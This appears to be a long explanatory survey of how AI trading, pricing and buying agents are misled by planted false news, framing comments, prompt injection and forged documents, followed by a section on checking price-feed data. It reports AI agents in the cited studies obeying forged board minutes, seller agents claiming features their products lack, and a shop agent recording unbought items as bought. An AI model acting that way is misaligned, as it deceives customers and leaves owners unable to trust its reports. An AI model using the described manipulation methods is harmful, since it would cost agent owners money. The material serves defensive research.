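If the agent already owned the stock, the success rate was 0%. The agent was going to sell anyway, so when a false report led it to sell, the scoring counted the decision as unchanged. The 0% is therefore not evidence of safety. The scoring can also overstate success, because it counted an agent with no shares switching from hold to sell. That agent's instructions described selling only as a way to close a position, so some of those successes might never have led to a trade.

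A more cautious trading style helped in some cases. In a test on five stocks, instructing the agent to trade only on very clear trends cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 28%. The rate fell to zero for three of the stocks but stayed at 70% for Amazon and Tesla, which the agent was already planning to buy.

### Larger models

Wang and Saxena gave five of the strongest attacks to two more capable OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs of each.

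| Model | Invented facts | Sentiment claims | Invented indicators | Several invented sources | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o could notice that the invented indicators conflicted with the real ones in its input, but nothing there contradicted a report of an arrest. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, acted on false facts less often but on false indicators more often. Each of these rates comes from only 15 or 30 runs, so the safest reading is that neither model solved the problem. All three models date from before 2026.

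In most of these tests, the false text came at the end of the news under a label that marked it as adversarial. When the researchers later removed the label and put the text first, as an ordinary headline, the attack's success rate rose from 34% to 60% against GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 46% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They changed the label and the position together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Anyone testing an agent should put the false report where a real one would appear, because Claude's vulnerability didn't show up in the labelled test.

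### Teams of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs on eight stocks. In each design, the same trader made the final decision.

| Design | How the team works | Success rate, compared with the single agent's normal decision | Success rate, compared with the team's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and decides | 75% | 75% |
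| Debate | Three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole debate | 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 28.5% | 31% |
| Hierarchy | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, who reports to the trader | 9% | 9.5% |

The last column helps avoid a false impression of safety. A team that rarely trades might hold where the single agent would buy, for reasons unrelated to the attack.

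Debate failed because the analysts discussed the false report until they appeared to agree on it, and the trader acted on that agreement. In the hierarchy, the aggregator weighed the report against the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators, then passed on a hedged summary. The false story still appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run, so the protection came from the trader refusing to act on a weak case.

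The hierarchy is the most promising defence in the study. Wang and Saxena put its false-alarm rate near zero on ordinary news, when only one of the eight stocks led to a trade, but they did not show whether it would act on a true report of an arrest. A system that ignored all dramatic news would have resisted these attacks just as well, but its owner would lose money whenever the news was real. The extra model calls also take time, which matters if the owner hopes to trade before others do.

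A hierarchy of agents also depends heavily on the one that makes the final decision. When Na and colleagues tampered with that agent's input, the attack succeeded on 95.5% to 98.9% of the days when it could have changed the decision. An outsider doesn't have the system access this requires, but an owner should still put a separate check after the final agent.

Several articles can support a claim without providing independent evidence for it. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) describes a language model that estimated the chance of future events. It put the chance that Tether, the company behind a widely used digital dollar, would be insolvent in 2025 at 15%, then at 95% after it was given five invented articles. Across many questions, five such articles flipped 74% of eligible forecasts. Accepting only approved publishers removed the average effect, but the software did not verify publishers'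 names, and the flip rate was 77% when the attacker put an approved publisher's name on the articles.

### Three models from 2026

For the simulated crash described earlier, Wang and Saxena recorded the decisions of GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 324 times, in cases that varied the recent price changes and whether the position was new or already down 3%. Half the cases included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

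DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case where they were given the report, and Luna sold in 77%. They nearly always sold the whole position. Luna never traded without the report, so its sales can't have been a reaction to price. When the researchers substituted other bad news and added a risk manager's advice to the prompt, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases for each combination of news and advice, and Luna in at least 20.

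These results qualify two findings from the 15-stock experiment. Removing the source had made the arrest report harmless to GPT-4o-mini, but the newer models sold shares in response to a report that never had a source. Agents that already own shares are also clearly vulnerable if they would otherwise have kept them.

The researchers also replayed old hoaxes. Luna held in 318 of 324 decisions about the false Associated Press (AP) tweet of 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. In 307 of those answers, it wrote that the news needed confirmation. An owner can't rely on that caution, because Luna usually sold on the equally unconfirmed report of an investigation. Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions when the AP tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other answers identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President",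 it sold in 96%. Gemini probably learned about the famous hoax in training, and that knowledge wouldn't help it recognize a new one.

### Altered headlines and adaptive misinformation

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured how much money was lost to altered news, rather than how trading decisions changed. The system it tested traded ten large US stocks by combining a price forecast with a score for how positive the day's headlines were. The attacker could alter the headlines about one company on one day, as a dishonest editor might. One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the software no longer recognised the company. The other added negative words that human readers could not see on the web page.

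The researchers simulated about 8,000 such attacks and followed each to the end of a 14-month test. Without an attack, the system returned 19.2%. Disguised letters lowered the return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or about $37,000 on a $1 million account, and hidden words lowered it by 3.2 points, or about $32,000. The worst attack lowered the return by 17.7 points, while another raised it by 4.6, because one changed trade alters the money available for every later trade. The account usually remained profitable, so its owner might never suspect an attack. Software can remove both tricks before the model reads the headline, but that would not stop a false report written in ordinary, visible words.

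In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that makes small changes to genuine news, checks which kinds of change affected the trading agent's earlier decisions, and uses those more often. Over 60 days of bitcoin trading, it changed 16 decisions (26.7%). It also edited the agent's instructions, which an outsider normally can't do, to encourage habits such as overconfidence. Without those edits, it changed 14 decisions.

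Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. This may be because the agent read fewer false reports, rather than because it became more sceptical. The share of false items among the news it retrieved fell from 69% to 42%, a larger proportional drop than the fall in changed decisions.

### Comparing the success rates

The success rates for a simple false report (62%) and an attacker that learns (27%) are not directly comparable, because the agents, the assets, the attackers' powers and the definition of success all differed.

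| Study | What the attacker could do | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Add one public post | Any change in the action or number of shares | 62% |
| Na and colleagues | Replace one news article in ten | Decisions moved to the attacker's target, on days when the agent would have decided otherwise | 19% to 22% |
| Liu and colleagues | Add false news every day, learn from the results and alter the agent's instructions | Any change in the decision | 27% |
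| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter one company's headlines for a day | Return lost over 14 months | 3 to 4 percentage points on average |

The same attack can score differently under two of these definitions. Suppose an agent would normally buy on four days out of ten and hold on six, and an attacker wants it to buy. The attack turns three of the holds into purchases but accidentally turns one purchase into a hold. Its success rate is 40% if every changed decision counts (four of ten days), but 50% if the rate is the share of holds turned into purchases (three of six).

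Neither percentage measures how much money the owner lost. In the bitcoin experiment, the agent returned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under the strongest one. Three weaker attacks changed 15% to 22% of decisions and raised the return to between 40% and 53%. Na and colleagues found that even the attack on the final decision-maker typically left the value of a $100,000 portfolio unchanged.

Experiments with dramatic fake news may also exaggerate how closely agents follow ordinary news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared agents that could see real headlines with agents that could not. Seeing bad news about a stock they owned raised the agents' rate of selling it by only 1.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range (−1.7 to +4.5) that includes zero. The agents were already selling these stocks more often than others because of their prices. An invented arrest differs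 from most real headlines because it is severe and the price has not yet reacted to it.

### Whether an attacker would profit

Wang and Saxena also ran their small agent through two months of historical prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 of borrowing power. A single false report made little difference. On average, the account ended $30 above its normal result after good news and $125 above it after bad news. False good news every day left the account $1,309 above its normal result on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while false bad news every day left it $309 below. The gain from daily good news came with risks that someone else had chosen for the owner, and the account's largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average.

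To profit from the false news, an attacker must also make a separate trade, such as buying just before the agents do. Wang and Saxena estimate that this might earn about $10 for each agent that reacts, but they based the figure on a rough assumption about how far orders move prices and did not test it. They assumed a thinly traded stock, and the gain would be smaller for the companies in their simulation.

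There may be enough agents for this to work, since 1,000 is less than 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents that the brokerage Robinhood reported by September 2026. But those 1,000 agents would have to read the same post, follow the same stock and react within a short time, and no experiment here measured how many would. The attacker would also need a brokerage account and enough money to trade ahead of them, and would have to subtract trading costs and the expected penalty for fraud from the $10,000.

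## Misleading AI agents that set prices or buy goods

An invented news story can make a trading agent sell. An agent that sets prices may also react to how true figures are formatted, or to a vague remark about the market. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tested both on competing agents in a simulated market.

### How the simulated market works

In the main version, two firms sell similar products that cost them $1 each, and a language model sets each firm's price. Before every round, the model reads both firms' prices for the last five rounds, its own firm's profits and the formula that determines demand. Customers tend to choose the cheaper product, but some prefer the other one and some buy nothing. Each simulation lasts 300 rounds. The attacker is one of the two firms and can edit the market data that its rival's agent reads, but not the agent's instructions or the model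 itself.

Lee and Park tested three kinds of edit. Some changed the format of competitors' prices, such as from 1.47 to 147 cents or to words. Others changed the order in which the firms appeared. The rest added one sentence of commentary about demand, costs or competitors. One such sentence falsely claimed that demand was weakening, although demand followed the same formula throughout.

The researchers measured the results with a profit index:

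*index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (highest joint profit − competitive profit)*

Competitive profit is what each firm earns when neither could earn more by changing only its own price. The highest joint profit is what each would earn if the two set their prices together, as a monopoly would. The average covers all firms over the last 50 rounds. The table converts the index into money for two firms that share 100 potential customers a round.

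| Index | What it means | Profit per firm, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both firms charge the monopoly price, $1.92 | $33.75 |
| 0 | Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22.29 |
| −1.95 | The firms break even on average | $0 |
| −4.13 | Both charge $0.50, the lowest price the simulation allows | A loss of $24.97 |

Because the index averages the firms' profits, it doesn't show which of them gained or lost.

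### One sentence about demand

The comment about weakening demand did the most damage. When it appeared in the target's input, the index for Google's Gemma-9B model fell from −0.151 to −3.838. In the 100-customer example, the average went from a profit of about $20.60 a round to a loss of about $21.70. Assuming both firms charged the same price, that price fell from about $1.43 to 57 cents, which is less than the $1 it cost to supply the product.

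| Model | Index without the comment | Index with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 |
| Qwen-14B | −0.53 | −1.92 |
| Qwen-32B | −1.45 | −1.90 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.60 | −1.94 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 |
| Llama-70B | 0.05 | −1.83 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 |
| Gemma-27B | −1.85 | −1.89 |

Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen models, the index fell most for the 14-billion-parameter version, and Llama-70B lost nearly all its profit. Gemma-27B's index hardly changed, but the model had almost no profit to lose. Size may have helped models avoid selling at a loss, as the smaller ones in the table did, since every model with at least 14 billion parameters ended close to the break-even point of −1.95.

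Lee and Park also tested three commercial models. The index for GPT-4o fell from 0.61 to −1.88, and GPT-4o-mini did about as badly. The index for Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one of the twelve models released after 2024, fell from 0.72 to −0.41, but the model still made a profit.

When the target's price fell, the attacker's own agent lowered its price too. With two firms, the attacker's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's, depending on the model and the comment. A profit-maximising firm in this market would match only about 42% of a small change in the target's price. With three firms, the other two firms' prices each moved 65% to 99% as far as the target's.

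An attacker who makes a rival cut its price may therefore lose its own profit too. The attack would make more sense for a large customer who wants lower prices, or for a firm that can survive losses longer than its competitor. Firms could not go bankrupt in the simulation, so it did not test whether outlasting a competitor would work.

A rival would usually prefer to raise the target's price, as in the earlier experiments on learned pricing rules. For Qwen-7B, a comment about a shift towards premium pricing made almost no difference, but writing competitors' prices in words raised the index from −1.75 to −0.42.

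The evidence on formats is less consistent for other models. Llama-8B's index rose by an average of 1.28 across the seven formats, but without any attack it scored −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in a later set of runs, a difference larger than that apparent rise. The weak-demand comment had a much clearer effect, cutting Llama-8B's index to between −2.9 and −4.0 in every set of runs. Neutral sentences in the same position changed the index far less, so the added length doesn't explain the fall.

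All these results rest on the strong assumption that a rival can edit what the agent reads. Lee and Park suggest that a company that formats price data or supplies market commentary could provide this access, but they don't claim that anyone has used it. An outsider who only publishes a gloomy comment couldn't ensure that the agent finds it or control the number format. The simulated agents also had the exact demand formula, so they didn't need comments about demand. A real shop doesn't have that formula, and a comment might be the best information it has.

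### Cleaning the input and limiting the price

Lee and Park tested two defences. The first, input cleaning, runs a short program over the market data before the agent reads them, which deletes lines labelled as market signals, removes dollar signs and certain added notes, and converts whole-cent amounts to dollars. The second, price bounds, sets limits that the agent is told to follow and that code enforces. The price must stay between $1.00 and $2.50, can't be below cost, and can't change by more than 15% a round.

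| Model | No comment, no defence | Comment, no defence | Comment, input cleaning | Comment, price bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | −1.41 | −1.85 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | −0.21 | −1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | −1.45 | −1.74 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 0.36 | −1.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | −1.95 | 0.61 | −1.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | −1.88 | 0.08 | −1.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.72 | −0.41 | 0.59 | −1.09 |

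The cleaning program removed the tested comments because the researchers always put them on a line with the same label. The agent then read the same data it would have read without an attack, so the remaining differences from the first column are probably random variation. An attacker could get past the program by putting the same remark inside a product description. The program also did not change prices written in words or the order of the firms, and it would delete a true warning about demand along with a false one.

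Price bounds stopped the target from selling below cost, but the agents still charged so little that the firms made almost no money. For the four small open models, average profit in the 100-customer example was about $0.70 to $2.90 a round. The 15% limit could only slow the fall in prices, since three cuts of that size take a price from $1.47 to the $1 floor.

The bounds also changed prices when there was no attack. In a separate set of runs, they raised Qwen-7B's index from −1.52 to 0.84, a level close to monopoly profits, which the owner might welcome but customers would not. With Haiku, the bounds made the attack worse. The researchers didn't test the instructions and the enforcing code separately, so the cause is unclear.

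They also wrote three comments meant to make the agent distrust its reference prices. Two of them kept Gemma-9B's index at about −1.8 despite the bounds, but none of the three did more harm than the original comment.

Lee and Park detected the attacks from the internal activity of four open models with almost no errors. However, they trained and tested their detectors on the same attacks. Such detectors detect the presence of a comment but not whether it is false.

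### Customers who bargain with a shopkeeping agent

A customer who can chat with an agent can try to mislead it without access to its data supplier. For about a month in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

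Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how customers talked an AI agent running a shop into offering many discount codes and even giving away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. It also lost money without being manipulated. The shop's value fell most steeply after the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

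Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, and it reported to a second agent that acted as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. It ran on the same model as the agent it managed, which probably explains why it was no stricter.

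Counting discounts alone would have made the manager look far more effective than it was. Suppose a shop cuts its $2 discounts from 100 to 20, but its $20 refunds rise from 10 to 30. It saves $160 on discounts but pays out $400 more in refunds.

The shop's results improved in the second phase, and Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the models and tools also changed, and staff had begun to tire of asking for deals, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

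The agent was easier to mislead when strangers used it. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal installed the shop in its newsroom and gave nearly 70 journalists access to the agent. According to the newspaper's account, republished by To Vima, one journalist cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt. Anthropic then installed the newer version, which included the manager agent. A journalist forged a company document and the minutes of a board meeting that suspended all profit-making sales. Both agents accepted the forgeries, and everything was free again.

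Anthropic said the long conversation history might have made the agent lose track of its goals, and that the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. Neither agent had a reliable way to check who was on the board.

Some evidence suggests progress since then. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 25 Fortune journalists tested a newer Andon Labs agent. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that declared a request officially approved. But the journalists had been asking for things such as firearms and marijuana, so the agent may have refused because of the goods rather than the forgery. A forged letter about a discount would better test its pricing. The agent also lost track of orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and recorded some items as bought when they were not. An owner who tests an agent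 with one customer at a time would miss that failure.

### Buying agents and the first offer

Buying agents face the same problem, because sellers write most of what these agents read. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating. It searches, exchanges messages with restaurants, receives offers and pays for one.

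The researchers let some businesses manipulate their descriptions by inventing awards, making up customer numbers or spreading fear about competitors. Some also added prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most attempts, although a strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulating business.

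Every model, including those that resisted false claims, strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A restaurant could therefore win most orders by replying first, without making false claims or offering the best price.

More choice also led to worse purchases. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and only 4% with GPT-4o. A seller might exploit this by flooding a marketplace with near-duplicate listings, but the researchers didn't test that.

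### What a sentence on a product page is worth

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied how AI agents choose products in a mock online shop. The researchers showed eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. For identical products in the same column, their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the top row 3.4 times as often as the one below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Gemini chose the bottom row more often before an update and the top row more often after it, so an agent's owner can't assume that test results still hold after the supplier updates the model.

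The researchers then gave a seller's agent data on competitors' sales and asked it to improve one product's description. A single rewrite raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. With eight products, the average share is 12.5%, so such a gain would matter to a typical seller. However, the increase was statistically significant in only 25% of the experiments.

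Market share is a poor measure of very persuasive text, because any two sentences that make an agent choose a product every time look equally strong. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by measuring the effect in money. They showed an agent two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They tested headphones and coffee machines, and swapped the order of each pair to cancel out any preference for the product listed first.

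With each of six kinds of wording, agents chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, depending on the wording. A seller of $100 headphones could therefore charge $101.60 with the weakest wording, or $121.40 with the strongest, and an agent would still choose them half the time. The experiment ran 113,472 trials, mostly on older models such as GPT-4o. The owner of a newer buying agent can repeat the method with the agent's own model and products.

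Some of these premiums may be reasonable. If 10,000 people really did buy a product, that is some evidence of quality, and a sensible shopper might pay a little more for it. A premium is harder to justify when the wording adds no information. One product was described as kept by nine out of ten buyers, and the other as returned by one in ten. Both describe the same return rate, but the positive version commanded one of the largest premiums in the study.

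Sellers as a group may gain nothing from planting manipulative text. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work on AI search assistants in which recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers did this.

### Persuasion, presentation and falsehood

These experiments mix three kinds of influence that need different defences: ordinary persuasion, meaning requests or product praise that contain no false claims; misleading presentation, meaning true facts arranged to favour one choice; and falsehoods.

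| Influence | Example | Defence | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion | A customer keeps asking for a discount | A fixed rule about who qualifies | A forged document stating that the customer qualifies |
| Misleading presentation | "Nine out of ten buyers keep it" | Convert all offers to the same format and vary their order | A false return rate in the correct format |
| Falsehood | An invented restaurant award | Check the claim with the organisation that gives the award | A true but slanted claim, or a plea that makes no claim |

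If the figures were right, both statements about returns would pass a fact-check, but the agent would still prefer the positive one. Converting both to "return rate: 10%" would remove the difference in wording. But if a seller's true return rate were 30%, the standard format would only make the false 10% easier to compare with other products.

Lee and Park call their market comments a form of framing, which suggests misleading presentation. But the comment about weakening demand was also false in their market, so a check against recent sales might have exposed it. The same check would not have caught rewriting $1.47 in words, because the price was correct.

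If a buyer tells its agent to ignore all sales language, the agent will miss the useful facts that such language sometimes contains. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) therefore tests praise, such as "superb battery", separately from information that a buyer can verify, such as "12 hours of battery life".

Sellers' own agents may also invent such claims. *Toolflation* (2026) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which merchant agents, told to beat a rival, claimed features that their products lacked, even when instructed to be honest. *Toolflation* checks each claim by a seller's agent against both the evidence the agent had and what the product actually does. If a battery lasts 12 hours and the agent advertises 20, the claim is dishonest if the agent's records say 12, but an honest mistake if they say 20. Because the seller's records can be wrong, a buyer's agent should look for an independent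 test of the battery.

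## Checking data before it affects a decision

A buying agent that looks for an independent battery test can still go wrong if the test is forged, years old or copied from the seller's website. An owner can screen any input with five checks, in this order:

1. Authenticate the source.
2. Check the data's age and format.
3. Compare independent sources.
4. Test whether the value is plausible.
5. Decide how much weight the data may carry.

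The later checks depend on the earlier ones. Comparing five sources is pointless if one attacker can pose as three of them, and prices may differ without any manipulation if one of them is an hour old.

### Authenticating the source

A publisher can sign data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key produced the data and that nobody has changed them since.

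A valid signature proves only who sent the data, so false data from a mistaken, dishonest or hacked source will pass. The false tweet about the White House came from the real Associated Press (AP) account, and Internet Wire did issue the false Emulex release. A signature also covers only one step in the data's path. If the hotel's supplier signs its list of rivals' prices, the hotel knows that the supplier sent the list, but not whether a rival invented one of the prices.

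The software must reject anything it can't verify. Bonzo Lend's price feed failed to do this when it accepted a blank signature. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a similar weakness. If a lending program's price request fails, the program may receive a zero and treat it as the price.

In 2022, an attacker exploited Twindex, a blockchain platform whose price feed let anyone trigger an update. The attacker distorted the market, then immediately triggered an update so that the feed would record the distorted price. A price feed's owner should therefore control who can request an update as well as who can supply the price.

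### Checking age and format

An old price still has a valid signature, so if a token falls from $1 to 50 cents, an attacker could resend the earlier signed price of $1. To prevent this, the publisher must include the time in the signed message, and the software must reject messages older than a set limit.

A strict age limit also rejects genuine data. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (Kamat, 2026) compares prices from Pyth, a feed that many blockchain programs use, with those on the exchange OKX. Over 57 days, the median Pyth price was two seconds old, but rejecting prices at least five seconds old would have discarded 21.4% of the 164,002 observations. Older prices tended to differ more from OKX's, although the correlation was only about 0.28.

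Kamat counted 21 delays of over a minute, the longest lasting 213 seconds. They came from seven interruptions that each affected bitcoin, ether and SOL together, so a program couldn't have detected them by comparing the age of one asset's price with another's.

Some feeds leave a price unchanged on purpose. Chainlink, another large supplier of price feeds, publishes an update when the price has moved by more than a set percentage or when a maximum time has passed. If those settings are 0.5% and one hour, a 50-minute-old price may mean that the market has stayed within 0.5% of that price or that the feed has failed. The lender can't tell which from the feed alone until the hour is up. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), which models the risks of blockchain lending, accordingly treats delay and manipulation as separate problems when it scores a price feed.

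Format checks cover currency, units, decimal places and impossible values such as zero. They stop a program from reading 147 cents as $147, but they would not have stopped Moonwell from valuing a $2,200 token at $1.12, which is a valid dollar amount. Input cleaning for pricing agents has the same limitation, because it can remove a labelled comment without establishing whether the comment is true.

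### Finding sources that are really independent

Two sources are independent only if the same false statement or the same attacker can't easily corrupt both. Five news outlets that repeat one social media post count as one source. The owner should trace each report to its origin and count the origins. An outlet adds evidence if its own reporter called the company or read the court record, but not if it only cites another outlet.

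Prices published separately can also share an origin. In *Signals and Spoils*, Sevim and Torres (2026) studied 63 Chainlink feeds on Ethereum and three other blockchains on 10 October 2025. Each blockchain has its own network of computers, which collect prices, sign them and publish the median. The networks drew on largely identical data from exchanges and data companies at nearly the same time. A lender that uses prices from two networks has a backup if one network fails, but both prices may be wrong if the exchange data are false.

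Counting signatures can give the same false reassurance. The figures in Sevim and Torres imply about 20 signed prices per update on Ethereum and ten on the other blockchains. If the 20 computers signing those prices all read the same exchange, an attacker who moves the price on that exchange moves all 20 signed prices.

Disagreement doesn't prove an attack either. The networks published their updates at different times, so a new price on one blockchain could predict the next price on another. A lender that stopped whenever two networks differed would often stop because one was a few seconds behind.

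### Mean and median with five prices

Suppose five independent sources each report $1 for a token, and an attacker makes some of them report $4.

| Sources under the attacker's control | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| One | $1.60 | $1.00 |
| Two | $2.20 | $1.00 |
| Three | $2.80 | $4.00 |

Suppose a pricing system combines prices from five sources, and the honest sources all report $1. An attacker must control three sources to set the median, but only one to set the mean. If one source falsely reports $16, the mean rises to $4. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest prices before averaging, stays at $1 with one false source but rises to $6 if two sources report $16.

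An attacker who controls only one or two of five sources can still move the median a little. Suppose the five sources would honestly report 98 cents, 99 cents, $1, $1.01 and $1.02. If the attacker makes the two lowest report $4 instead, the median rises from $1 to $1.02. That change is harmless to most lenders, but someone with a very large bet on the price could profit from it.

*ACon$^2$* (2022) points out that the median also hides how much the sources disagree. Prices of 20 cents, 50 cents, $1, $3 and $5 have a median of $1, but five prices close to $1 can also have that median. The owner should also check the spread, and refuse to act when it is unusually wide.

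These examples assume that a false price costs the same whatever its size. When the sources are trading pools, the attacker has to buy tokens to move each price. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the attacker's loss as

*loss = dollars in the pool × (√r + 1/√r − 2)*

where *r* is the factor by which the price rises. In the earlier example, with $1,000 in the pool, quadrupling the price costs $500. Applied to five such pools, the formula gives the following minimum losses.

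| Combined price the attacker wants | Loss if the lender uses the median | Loss if the lender uses the mean |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1,500 | About $2,170 |
| $100 | $24,300 | About $20,300 |

The mean is harder to attack than the median at $4 because the attacker has to move one pool a very long way or move several. At $100 the mean is cheaper to attack, because each extra dollar costs less to add once the price is already badly distorted. The attack on YieldBlox raised a price roughly a hundredfold, and the median is safer at that level of distortion.

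The formula assumes that other traders correct the price before the attacker can sell the tokens back. An attacker who buys and sells the tokens in a single transaction may lose little more than fees. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) proves that the median is the best defence when the attacker's cost depends mainly on how many prices they move and hardly at all on how far they move each one. The mean is best when larger distortions become increasingly expensive and there is no fixed cost for each price. A trimmed mean suits cases in between. This helps explain why blockchain feeds often use medians, while traditional financial benchmarks typically use means.

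If a lender takes the median price from five pools and counts them equally, an attacker only has to manipulate the three smallest. Suppose those three hold $10,000 each and the other two hold $100,000 and $1 million. Quadrupling the median then costs only $15,000. If the lender weights each pool by its size, the attacker must manipulate the largest pool, which costs $500,000. Müller and colleagues show that no other weighting makes the cheapest attack on a median more expensive. But the largest pool now has more than half the total weight, so the median is always that pool's price. Manipulating the smaller pools no longer affects the lender, but any error in the largest pool's price does.

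### Averaging a price over time

A lender with only one source can average its price over a period. For example, the period could be half an hour, divided into 150 intervals of 12 seconds. The true price is $1 throughout, but an attacker raises the source's price to $4 in some of the intervals.

*average = (true intervals × $1 + false intervals × $4) ÷ 150*

| False intervals | Average over time | Median over time |
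|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.02 | $1.00 |
| 17 | $1.34 | $1.00 |
| 50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 76 | $2.52 | $4.00 |

If the lender lends 75% of the average price, defaulting is profitable once the average exceeds $1.33. With the price held at $4, the average takes 17 intervals to get there, or nearly three and a half minutes, during which other traders can sell at the false price and correct it.

However, one interval is enough if the false price is above $51. In the pool with $1,000, that takes a purchase of about $6,140, so averaging gives thinly traded tokens much less protection than the first row suggests. A median over time would ignore that interval however high the price went.

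In a large pool, a time-averaged price is much harder to manipulate than the current price. *Anatomy of a Multi-Block Attack*, published by HackerNoon, reports simulated attacks on a pool for ether and USDC that held nearly $70 million. Raising the current price by 56% would have cost about $1.7 million, while moving the time average by 20% within one block would have cost $599 billion. If the attacker held the false price for ten blocks, the cost of moving the average fell to about $200 million. The danger therefore depends on how long a false price can last before other traders correct it.

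Averaging also delays the response to real price changes. If a token's price falls from $1 to 50 cents at the start of the window, the average is 75 cents halfway through. A lender advancing 75% of the average would then lend 56 cents against a token worth 50 cents. Until two-thirds of the window had passed, anyone could profit by borrowing and never repaying, without manipulating anything. The median over time would be worse at first, since it would stay at $1 until the halfway point and then drop to 50 cents.

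For new loans, a lender can avoid this problem by using the lower of the average and the latest price. It should not use that lower price to decide whose collateral to sell, because an attacker could push the latest price down briefly and buy other borrowers' collateral cheaply.

Averaging prices over a longer window makes attacks more expensive but prices less current, and *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) rightly concludes that the best length depends on the application. *ACon$^2$* attributes an attack on the lender Inverse Finance to a short window. It also cites research showing that attackers can reduce the cost of manipulating even a long average by colluding with the people who assemble blocks.

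In *Ormer*, Bai, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the delay using trading-pool prices from January 2022 to September 2023 and windows of 25 blocks. They treated the exchange Binance as the true market. Ormer is also the name of their own method, which estimates a median over time and then adjusts it to follow the market faster.

| Method | Average error | Largest error | Overall delay behind Binance |
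|---|---|---|---|
| Chainlink | 0.18% | $136 | 249 seconds |
| Ormer, faster version | 0.21% | $169 | 532 seconds |
| Time average | 0.25% | $202 | 1,049 seconds |
| Time median | 0.26% | $204 | 983 seconds |

The average and the median performed almost equally in this test, even though they respond very differently to a short attack. The test compared recorded prices, and Bai and colleagues took closeness to Binance's prices as a sign of resistance to manipulation, which is a separate quality.

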